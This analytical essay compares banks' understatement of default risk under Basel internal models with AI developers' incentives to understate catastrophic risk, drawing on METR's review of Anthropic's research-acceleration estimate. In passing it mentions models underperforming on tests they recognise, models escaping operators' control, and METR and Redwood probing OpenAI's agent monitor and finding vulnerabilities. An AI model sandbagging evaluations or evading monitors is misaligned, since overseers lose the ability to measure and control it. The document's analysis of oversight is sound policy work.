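Their adjusted test allows for this correlation and for the persistence of bad times from one year to the next. With 200 borrowers and a PD of 5%, a correlation of 5% raises the threshold from 15 defaults to 20. Adding strong persistence raises it to 27. Under the assumptions that Casellina and colleagues call more realistic, the share of under-calibrated exposures falls to between 2.9% and 3.5%.

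| Year | Average PD | Default rate | Exposures failing the binomial test | Exposures failing the adjusted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 23.2% | 3.9% |
| 2018 | 2.1% | 1.6% | 26.0% | 6.7% |
| 2019 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| 2020 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 17.3% | 4.9% |
| 2021 | 2.0% | 1.1% | 10.0% | 5.5% |
| 2022 | 1.9% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| 2023 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 17.2% | 2.4% |
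| 2024 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 12.1% | 0.0% |

The adjusted test is lenient, partly because the way it models persistence also makes the economy's swings larger. An assumed correlation of 5% has the effect of about 13%, and 10% has the effect of about 24%. Casellina and colleagues say they chose this form to show how wide the range of results could be, and do not claim it is more realistic than the alternatives. They also took the persistence of 80% from earlier research, whereas their own eight years of data suggest about 40%, which would put the under-calibrated share at 3.5% to 5.5%.

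A lenient test raises few false alarms but also misses real errors. Suppose a bank reports a PD of 5% for 200 borrowers whose true PD is 10%. If the test's threshold is 27 defaults, the bank would still pass in about three years out of four. Passing a single year's test is therefore weak evidence that a PD is right.

### A persistent minority

Several years of data are more informative than one. Casellina and colleagues also took the second-highest of the yearly default rates in each grade and tested whether it was too high for the reported PD. With a PD of 1% and eight years of data, a grade fails if that rate is above 2.27%. The test allows for correlated defaults, and 16.1% of exposures still failed it. If every PD were exactly right, about 5% of grades would fail by chance, or about 11% if bad times persist as much as they seem to in these data. The higher failure rate suggests that chance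 does not explain all of the failures, although the 16.1% is a share of exposures rather than grades, so a few large grades can shift it.

The results for individual banks also point to a minority with lasting problems. A fifth of the banks had no failures in any year, even on the strict binomial test. At one bank, more than half of the exposures failed in every year from 2018 to 2024. Almost 85% of the banks with failures in at least five years still had failures in 2024.

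The effect on capital looks small. Raising the default probabilities that failed the binomial test would lower the banks' combined Tier 1 ratio of 15.7% by 0.10 percentage points, or by 0.04 points with the adjusted test. One bank's ratio, though, would fall by almost 1.4 points.

These figures are small partly because loans to smaller firms made up only about 5.5% of the banks' total RWA. A fall of 0.10 points therefore corresponds to raising the RWA on these loans by roughly a tenth. The calculation also raises each failing PD only to the lowest value that would pass the test, which is below the actual default rate. However, it does not lower PDs in grades where they were too high, which makes the figures larger.

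The study does not test the incentive to understate risk. It does not examine whether banks with less capital had lower PDs relative to defaults, or whether two banks gave the same firm different PDs. These data could contain a link between weak capital and low estimates that no one has looked for. The study also leaves out LGD, where the ECB's inspectors found the most serious faults.

### The 2026 benchmarking report

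Every year the EBA compares banks' risk estimates across the European Union. Its report on the 2025 exercise (EBA, 2026) covers 99 banks and more types of loan than the backtest. It compares PDs at the end of 2024 with the average default rate over ten years, which is a better benchmark for a PD than a single year's rate. On average, PDs were higher than the default rate for every type of loan.

Banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were less good at separating banks with risky borrowers from banks with safe ones. When the EBA sorted banks into four groups by their ten-year default rates, average PDs generally rose from one group to the next, but the groups overlapped widely. For company loans, the two groups with the fewest defaults had nearly the same PDs. Factors other than borrowers' risk still explain a good part of the differences between banks' PDs.

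National supervisors and the ECB also judged whether estimates that differed from the benchmark were justified. For several types of loan, they considered 10 to 13% of estimates unjustifiably low, while the share they considered unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5%. If these errors were random, they would probably be split more evenly between low and high. But supervisors worry more about low estimates, so they may be quicker to object to them.

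The report includes a new comparison between the PDs banks give supervisors and the PDs they must estimate for their accounts to decide how much to set aside for expected losses. This comes close to comparing reported estimates with private ones. If banks privately expected more defaults than they told supervisors, the accounting PDs should be higher, but for most banks they were lower. The median accounting PD was 81% of the regulatory one for company loans under the advanced version of the IRB approach, and 63% for mortgages.

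This is some evidence against concealment, but not much. Regulatory PDs include safety margins and must reflect bad years as well as good ones, so in a good year they should be higher than an honest forecast. A high accounting PD also reduces reported profit, and Bischof and colleagues found that German banks improved borrowers' ratings when accounting rules made bad ratings costly. Banks therefore have an incentive to understate the accounting PD too, and it may not be the estimate they would act on with their own money. The accounting PD was higher than the regulatory PD at about a quarter of banks, and it would be sensible for a supervisor to look at those first.

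### Why the picture differs from 2008 to 2012

Economic conditions probably explain much of the change. The German data begin in a financial crisis, when defaults should exceed a long-run average, while the EBA's data begin well after one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments guaranteed loans and let borrowers postpone payments, which kept many firms from defaulting.

The yearly figures fit this explanation. Casellina and colleagues attribute the decline in failures partly to larger safety margins, but the average PD was lower in 2024 than in 2017. The ratio of PDs to defaults improved because defaults fell faster than PDs did. If the default rate returned to its 2017 level of 2.0%, the 2024 average PD of 2.1% would only just cover it, and 2017 was not a recession year. The margins may still have helped, because average PDs might have fallen further without them.

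But a recession cannot explain why estimated default probabilities in the German data varied with the lender's capital, or why they differed between banks lending to the same firm in the same year. The recent backtests do not repeat either comparison.

Stricter supervision has changed some estimates. The Targeted Review raised RWA by 12%, and Haselmann and colleagues found that large German banks raised their risk weights for the same firms after the ECB took over their supervision. Since 2022, banks have also had to follow EBA guidelines on how to calculate PDs and when to add a margin for poor data. According to the EBA, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of banks' average PDs for company loans narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. LGDs have not converged in the same way.

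Part of the improvement may come from fewer reporting errors. The backtest uses data from the EBA's benchmarking exercises for 2017 to 2020, and data from a new reporting form with more automatic checks from 2021. Failures on the binomial test dropped from 17.3% to 10.0% of exposures in the year of the switch.

The German study also covered different loans. It included companies of all sizes with loans of at least €1.5 million, while the backtest covered only smaller firms, which default often enough for a bank to learn from its own experience. In both studies, the largest errors were in the safest-looking grades. In the backtest, 6.8% of exposures with PDs below 1% failed the adjusted test, compared with 0.4% of the rest. Models for large companies, where defaults are rarest, remain mostly untested by this method.

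Banks also have more capital now. The banks in the backtest had an average Tier 1 ratio of 16.5%, and few were below 13%. The German banks with capital ratios above 16.7% had also reported cautious default probabilities. If banks understate risk when they need relief, we would expect cautious estimates from banks with this much capital. But capital requirements have risen since 2012, so a bank with a high ratio may still have little capital to spare.

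The recent record shows that banks can produce cautious PDs for years under close supervision and in a fairly good economy, but not what they would report in a deep recession, when capital is scarce. The EBA already sees signs that this caution may be weakening, because default rates on most household loans have risen since 2022 and some PDs have risen more slowly.

### Limits on what a model can save

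Regulators have also reduced how much capital a bank can save with a low estimate. The Basel Committee agreed on the main changes in 2017, as the last part of Basel III. The changes raised the lowest PD a bank may use for a company from 0.03% to 0.05%, and stopped banks from using their own LGD estimates for large companies and financial institutions.

The PD floor would have done little about the understatement in the German data, because even the safest-looking group of loans had an average reported PD of 0.06%. Some floors rose, but the EBA notes that new European rules cut the LGD floor for home mortgages from 10% to 5%, and that many banks' estimates would have been below 10% without the old floor.

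The output floor is a much stronger limit. A bank must also calculate RWA for all its assets under the standardised approach, and its final RWA cannot be lower than 72.5% of the result. If the standardised figure is €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Lowering its PDs further would not reduce that figure. A bank whose models give €85 billion can still reduce its RWA by lowering its PDs, but only to the €72.5 billion floor. CEPS's *Do not blame Basel* (2026) explains that the floor is a response to repeated findings that banks' RWA differ for reasons other than risk, and that it limits the models but still allows them.

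The leverage ratio does not depend on risk estimates, and theorists disagree about how it affects honest reporting. Basel III requires banks to hold capital equal to at least 3% of their total exposures. The European Union made this requirement binding in 2021. The UK has required 3.25% since 2017 but excludes deposits at the central bank from total exposures. American regulators loosened the additional leverage requirement for their largest banks in November 2025.

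### The output floor in late 2026

The European Union began applying the output floor at 50% in 2025 and is due to raise it to 72.5% in 2030. Eurofi (2026) notes that the rules also make temporary allowances for European circumstances, some of which last until the end of 2032. Walker (2025) reports in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* that once these allowances end, the floor would add about €500 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets, an average rise of 8%.

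The full floor may never take effect. *Europe rethinks capital rules after US retreat* (The Star, July 2026) reported that the European Commission had promised "clear proposals" to reform it, though a senior official played down the idea of abolishing it. Walker's *Rewriting the output floor* (2026) found that, among the options, making the temporary allowances permanent would cut requirements the most by 2033. The French supervisor wants permanent changes, while its Finnish and Dutch counterparts resist capital relief, according to Wilkes's *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (2026). Wilkes's *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive* (2026) reported that the EBA hoped to give its advice by the end of the year.

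The French case for reforming the output floor rests partly on the inspections. In *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*, Alexander (2026) reports that a deputy head of the supervisor argued that the Targeted Review and later model repairs had already dealt with unjustified differences in RWA. The evidence supports only part of this. PDs have converged and are mostly cautious, but LGDs have not clearly converged, supervisors still consider a tenth or more of the estimates in several portfolios unjustifiably low, and some banks were not due to finish their repairs until 2026. The repaired models have also not yet been tested in a recession, when the floor would still work.

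In January 2025 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its version of the reforms to January 2027 but kept 2030 as the date for the full 72.5% floor.

The United States announced in March 2026 that it would not adopt the output floor. Its proposal would also remove most of the internal models that large banks use for credit risk, leaving little for a floor to limit. CEPS therefore rejects the US approach as a precedent for Europe, which would be weakening the floor while keeping the models. Under the US proposal, a large bank could no longer reduce its capital requirement for most loans by reporting a lower PD. It would also need the same capital for many loans of very different risk, the weakness of Basel I that internal models were meant to fix.

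## What AI developers gain from a low risk estimate and what they stand to lose

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also assess how dangerous those models are. Like a bank under Basel II, a developer is worse off when its risk estimate is high. But regulators wrote the banks' capital formula and approved their risk models, while AI developers mostly choose their own tests and decide how much danger is acceptable.

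### How developers assess their own models

A developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or escaping its operators' control. Its safety policy sets capability thresholds, the levels of these abilities that require stronger safeguards or a halt. If the model crosses one, the developer might have to add filters that block dangerous requests, protect the model's files better against theft, or delay the release until both are ready. The developer usually publishes its findings when it releases the model.

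The developer can also change its own policy. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that early policies included commitments to pause, and that Anthropic replaced its commitments in 2026 with safety roadmaps and risk reports. A developer that can openly relax its own rules has less need to understate risk than banks did, since they could not rewrite the capital formula when it became expensive.

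A capability test does not measure risk in the way a probability of default (PD) does. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that a test score is only an input to a risk estimate, because it leaves out who might misuse the model and how the misuse would lead to harm. One method they review multiplies three probabilities:

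P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If the three probabilities are 80%, 5% and 10%, their product is 0.4%. A developer that lowered each by a quarter would get 0.17%, less than half as much. An outsider could hardly dispute any one of the three changes, because there is so little data on any of the probabilities.

### The law in late 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

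California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer sets its capability thresholds and what it does when a model crosses one, but the law does not set the thresholds itself.

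A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

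SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that picks the tests most likely to give a low risk estimate, and reports the results accurately, may not have broken the law. Banks with little equity similarly chose the more lenient of the permitted methods for measuring trading risk.

The governor signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules. That department also supervises banks. The final version cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely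 with California*. California's limit is $1 million per violation.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to comply. Touzet and colleagues note that the code explicitly calls for developers to model the risks as well as test for capabilities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the EU has developers disclose their assessments to regulators, while California has developers publish them.

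The European Commission also has stronger powers. It can evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. These powers were due to start in August 2026, so there is little record of their use yet.

The American state laws may not last. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. A Senate draft, which Stan described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models.

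### What a low estimate saves

A bank saves some capital whenever it lowers a reported PD that is above the regulatory minimum. In the earlier example, understating the risk of a €100 million loan saved about €53,000 a year. A developer saves nothing by lowering an estimate that was already below the threshold, but it could save a great deal by lowering one from just above the threshold to just below it.

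Suppose a test has a threshold of 50 points, and crossing it costs the developer $100 million in safeguards and delay. Understating the score by k points costs k² × $1 million in objections from staff and the risk of discovery, so understating by 5 points costs $25 million and understating by 12 costs $144 million. The two costs are equal at 10 points, so the developer would understate scores between 50 and 60 and report all others honestly. Outsiders would see too many models just under the threshold and hardly any just over it.

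Mehta also expects developers to time their releases around fixed thresholds, and proposes thresholds that move with the pace of progress. The closest evidence from banks is that trading exceptions jumped once a bank could expect to exceed the penalty limit anyway, though this finding rests on few observations.

The delay may cost more than the safeguards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that OpenAI had $3.7 billion in revenue in 2024 and projected $13 billion for 2025. If a three-month delay to a new model had set all of this growth back by three months, 2025 revenue would have been about $9.5 billion, or $3.5 billion less than projected. The real cost would be much smaller, since existing products also grow and revenue is not profit. But even a tenth of the $3.5 billion is 350 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

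A $1 million fine could not deter a developer that saves $350 million, even if detection were certain. The largest possible European fine on revenue of $13 billion would be $390 million, which would deter the developer only if it thought it had at least about a 90% chance of paying in full. Being caught has other consequences too, but fines are the part that legislators can set.

### Harm beyond the firm's worth

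A bank that makes a bad loan loses its own money first. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be people outside the company that developed the AI, and the company would pay for their losses only if courts held it liable and it had the money.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because there is nothing more to lose. The benefit of a precaution to such a firm is

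fall in the chance of an accident × the smaller of the harm and the firm's worth.

Suppose an AI accident would cause $100 billion of harm, and a $300 million safeguard would cut its probability from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so it is worth having. But a developer worth $20 billion can lose no more than that, so the safeguard would reduce its expected loss by only $100 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the developer were worth at least $60 billion.

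That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for any accident it causes. Shavell found the problem milder under a negligence rule, where taking proper care removes liability. If a court would count the safeguard as proper care, adopting it eliminates the developer's entire 1% chance of losing everything, and the safeguard pays for itself once the developer is worth $30 billion. But the court has to decide what proper care was, and the developer's own risk assessment is likely to be part of the evidence. A developer that reports a high risk and releases the model anyway gives future plaintiffs an argument, so it has another reason to report a low risk.

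A developer with limited assets also gains less from knowing the risk. If the developer is worth $20 billion, it would lose the same amount in a $100 billion accident as in a $20 billion one, so it has no financial reason to work out which is more likely. A bank needs a good private estimate of default risk to set its interest rates, even if it reports a different one, whereas a developer can set its prices without knowing the chance of a catastrophe. Regulators hoped the use test would reveal estimates that banks already had, but a developer may have no better estimate than the one it reports.

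Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked which developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Many start-ups could not, though OpenAI and Anthropic might manage by raising more money. The figures date from mid-2025 and the start-ups were growing fast, so the findings about them are probably out of date. But $20 billion is low for a catastrophe. A pandemic can cost trillions, more than any company could pay.

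Trout had expected developers' limited assets to be the main problem but concluded that the race for market share matters more. He doubts, though only on intuition, that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover an accident. He also argues that competition encourages developers to fix frequent faults, such as invented facts, because customers notice them, but gives little reward for preventing a rare disaster that no customer has experienced. If he is right, even a developer that could pay for its accidents would be tempted to understate catastrophic risk.

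### Who could catch a low estimate

Supervisors can compare a bank's estimated default probabilities with thousands of actual defaults, but AI catastrophes are too rare for a similar check. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year, ten years will pass without one about 82% of the time. At 1% a year the figure is 90%, so a decade without a catastrophe is almost no evidence of which estimate was right. It would take about 150 years without one to rule out the 2% estimate at the usual 5% level, but developers replace their models every few months.

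Touzet and colleagues write that the US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept probabilistic risk assessments for certification because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead produce evidence that others can check, such as measurements of the hull's strength. AI developers cannot yet produce equivalent evidence because they do not understand their models well enough to guarantee the models' behaviour.

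Smaller incidents are common enough to provide a record. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, and from 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary. But the summary will be anonymous and combine all developers' incidents, so only the state could compare a developer's incidents with that developer's earlier estimates.

Researchers could expose some of the inconsistency in bank models because several banks had rated the same borrower, but usually only the developer has full access to an AI model before its release. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors and how far those assessors were involved, but sets no minimum. How much outside testing can find also depends on the testers' access. Mehta proposes a way to count the hours experts spend trying to break a model, in which an hour with only the public interface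 counts a fifth as much as an hour with full access to the model's internals. On that scale, 1,000 hours of outside testing might count as 200. Mehta calls the weights placeholders, but a report can still list many hours of outside testing that could not have found much.

Insurers could be useful rival assessors, since they would lose money if their estimates were too low. At present they mostly avoid assessing the risk. Trout found that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which together include much of what an AI catastrophe might involve.

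Other developers know enough to judge a report but may lack the motive. An article in Lawfare notes that nearly every major developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates risk management, and proposes self-regulation under government supervision, like that of American brokerage firms. Members might expose a rival's low estimate to gain an advantage. But all of them would save money under lenient standards, so government supervisors would have to do much of the checking.

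A bank supervisor can also correct an estimate. The European Central Bank's review of banks' internal models raised risk-weighted assets by 12%. The European Commission now has comparable powers over AI models, but California's SB 53 does not let the state replace a developer's estimate with its own or block a release. New York's financial regulator has broad authority to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but it has not yet had a chance to use that authority.

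Any such authority will know less than the developers. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that regulators should therefore leave much of the work of identifying good safety practices to the companies, but it also warns that companies may comply only superficially or game the rules. The Basel Committee relied on similar reasoning when it let banks use their own models.

### A Basel-style floor for AI

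Mehta makes the most direct comparison with bank models. He argues that banks lowered their risk-weighted assets by choosing favourable assumptions, and that developers would do the same with any safety measure that determined their obligations. One measure he proposes is

ECAR = C × A × R,

where ECAR stands for effective compute-at-risk. C is the computing power used to train the model, A is how independently it can act and R is how widely its effects could spread. A and R run from 0 to 1. A developer that rates a model at 0.45 and 0.4 instead of 0.6 and 0.5 lowers its ECAR by 40%, although the model is exactly the same.

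Mehta's remedy resembles the banks' output floor. Officials would publish standard tables for scoring A and R, developers would disclose both their own result and the standard one, and auditors could check the scores. This would make the assumptions visible, which is useful even if nobody knows the right values. A binding floor is harder to justify because regulators based the banks' floor on fixed risk weights they had used and revised for decades, and nobody has comparable experience of scoring an AI model's independence. Mehta accepts that his measures could give false assurance and wants to test them in trials first.

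### What to look for

If developers understate risk to avoid costs, as some banks seem to have done, the five predictions in the table should hold. The table also gives a test for each prediction and an innocent explanation that the test would have to rule out.

| Prediction | Possible test | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates cluster just below thresholds | Compare developers' scores with outside scores for the same models, near thresholds and far from them | Developers deliberately stop short of the threshold to avoid the risk |
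| Estimates fall under commercial or funding pressure | Follow one developer before and after a rival's release or a funding round | Rushed testers miss things |
| Understatement comes from the choice of tests and assumptions, not altered results | Repeat the published tests, then try harder ones | Experts disagree about the right tests |
| Private conduct implies more risk than the report | Compare the report with internal security, limits on staff use and insurance purchases | Caution under uncertainty, or protection of trade secrets |
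| Gaps shrink under inspection | Compare estimates before and after an authority gains the power to inspect | Testing methods improve over the same period |

A sixth comparison, between rich and poor developers, could separate two motives that were hard to tell apart at banks. If developers understate risk mainly because their assets are limited, start-ups should understate it more than giants such as Alphabet. If they do so mainly to avoid delay in a race, rich developers should understate it about as much as poor ones that are equally close to a threshold.

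These tests need more data than exists. There are only a handful of frontier developers, fewer than the fifteen banks in the American syndicated-loan study, and each releases a few major models a year. Researchers will probably have to rely on case studies for some time.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

An AI risk estimate that is too low is much weaker evidence of a motive than a PD that is too low. Carelessness should push a bank's PDs in both directions, but it will mostly make capability tests err on the low side, because testers who lack time or skill miss abilities the model has but seldom report ones it lacks. Mehta notes that some models also underperform on tests they recognise.

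Developers may also gain from stressing danger, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, which may attract investors and staff. A bank, by contrast, wins no customers by calling its borrowers risky. Strict rules can also protect large developers from smaller rivals that cannot afford to comply, a side effect that Mehta warns about. The incentive to stress danger probably applies more to general warnings than to specific findings. A chief executive can warn that future AI might end civilisation without delaying a release, but a report that the current model has crossed a threshold may delay one. A developer's public warnings are therefore poor evidence that its formal assessments are cautious.

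Concern for their reputation could keep developers more honest than fines do, because a developer that caused a disaster might lose its customers and its best engineers. But Trout points out that a disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged the nuclear industry's, so each developer bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness.

Many people who work on AI safety chose the job because they fear these risks. They may refuse to sign a low estimate, or resign and say why, and California's law gives some legal protection to those who report dangers. The Lawfare article mentions several prominent resignations over safety, though it takes them as a sign that commercial pressure is winning. But someone who believes the world will be safer if their own company develops advanced AI first has a sincere reason to accept an optimistic estimate.

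Mehta adds that creditors continually reprice a bank's debt as its risk changes, but no market does this for the danger an AI model poses to outsiders. Also, no central bank could contain the damage if an AI system got out of control. This makes a low risk estimate more dangerous, but it also means AI developers lack one reason banks had for underestimating risk, since expecting a bailout encouraged banks to take risks.

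The worst outcomes would also harm the developers themselves. Limited liability protects a bank's shareholders, but it would not protect anyone from a pandemic or an AI system beyond human control. This should give a developer's leaders a strong personal reason to want an accurate estimate, but less reason to act on it if other companies don't. Suppose they believe the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if every company carries on and 9% if only theirs holds back. By holding back, they would fall behind their competitors and still face nine-tenths of the original risk.

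## How AI developers' risk assessments have compared with outside checks

Outsiders have been able to check only a few of the risk assessments that AI developers publish. The most detailed check examined how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied the company's internal data for eleven weeks in 2026. It found a speed-up close to Anthropic's private estimate, which the public version of the company's risk report had understated.

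### A threshold at twice the old pace

If AI systems speed up the work of building their successors, people have less time to find the dangers in one model before the next arrives. Anthropic's safety policy therefore has a capability threshold for this acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when it sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI, rather than extra computing power, must also be a plausible cause of the change.

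In the public version of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from data in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

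METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold that METR calls an early warning.

This case comes unusually close to a direct comparison of a developer's reported estimate with its private one. The public sentence was not false, because it matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it omitted that the evidence could barely distinguish 1.97 from 2. With an illustrative standard error of 0.3, the probability that the true factor exceeded two would be 46%. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower that probability, but a reader of the public version would probably have guessed one much lower still.

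This omission occurred when the true figure was near a threshold, which is when a developer gains most from a slightly low one. But a single figure just under the threshold is weak evidence of a motive, because any company whose pace is rising towards two will be just below it at some point, and the August report may have come out then. The policy's wording is a bigger problem for Anthropic, because it counts expected progress as well as observed progress. A company at about 1.97 that was building stronger models therefore had good reason to treat the threshold as met, or nearly met, in August.

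### What METR measured and what Anthropic redacted

METR published its own estimate on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

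The main public evidence is an index that combines many capability tests into one score per model. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

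Most of the METR team concluded from this and other evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026.

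Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up the research, but it was hard to tell by how much. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

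Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since helping rivals speed up could be dangerous. But the redactions leave the public with a weaker case for a high estimate than METR had. A reader who sees only the public part could defend a factor of 1.1. Bank supervisors also keep loan files confidential, but they can order a bank to correct its estimate, and METR has no such power over Anthropic.

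Some outsiders without access had expected a smaller speed-up than Anthropic reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic had already published estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 in reports accompanying two of its models. Its public figures were therefore below METR's but above what some well-informed outsiders had expected, so it seems unlikely that the company was determined to hide the speed-up.

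### One speed-up, several figures

The same research can produce very different figures, depending on what the developer measures.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 12 times | How much faster Anthropic's staff felt the best internal model made them, from informal polls |
| 8 times | Code that its engineers ship per quarter, compared with 2021 to 2025 |
| About 2 times | METR's judgement of how much faster the models improve |
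| 1.4 times | Rise in test scores in METR's analysis when it included all developers' models |

Cotra explains why a factor of 12 for staff and a factor of two for the models can both be right. Models improve because developers use more computing power and researchers find better methods. If computing power contributes c to each year's improvement and better methods contribute m, doubling the total while c stays the same requires methods to improve 2 + c/m times as fast. That is three times as fast if the two had contributed equally.

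Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the company gets no extra computing power for experiments, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour (3²). Cotra suggests the true figure may be around ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Anthropic gave the figure of eight in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how AI was speeding up AI development. From a similar figure, Kwa (2026) inferred in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagreed. By Cotra's reasoning, doubling researchers' output would speed up the models' progress by much less than a factor of two. The essay and the August report could therefore both be accurate, and each figure suited its document. But the larger figure appeared where it had no consequences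 under the safety policy, while the smaller one was used where the threshold was at stake. This fits the suggestion that developers can gain from general warnings but lose from specific findings.

### Earlier faults in Anthropic's assessments

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of its models automating research as very low. METR (2026) reviewed that assessment in May and agreed with the rating, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to support it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR thought the survey revealed little about the risk because it had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

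METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of information that had emerged since, including METR's own tests of the model. So Anthropic seems to have been right but more confident than its evidence justified. Bank rules require a larger margin of conservatism where data are poor, but Anthropic had no such obligation.

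These faults probably come more from haste than from a wish to mislead. Two months earlier, in March 2026, METR had given a more favorable review of another Anthropic assessment, the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It found the evidence generally clear, though some parts needed more analysis.

Anthropic itself disclosed a bigger error. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic now judged that its February verdict had been too favourable. According to a summary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low". It kept research automation at "low" but with less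 confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing alarming facts, on the assumption that the company was not leaving out worse ones. The disclosure is evidence against deliberate concealment, since outsiders might never have discovered the gap. But the February assessment was wrong in the company's favour, and nobody caught the mistake for eleven months.

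METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the ones that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this. Without an earlier estimate from OpenAI of how well the system worked, the test cannot show whether the company had overrated it.

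### What Anthropic told investors

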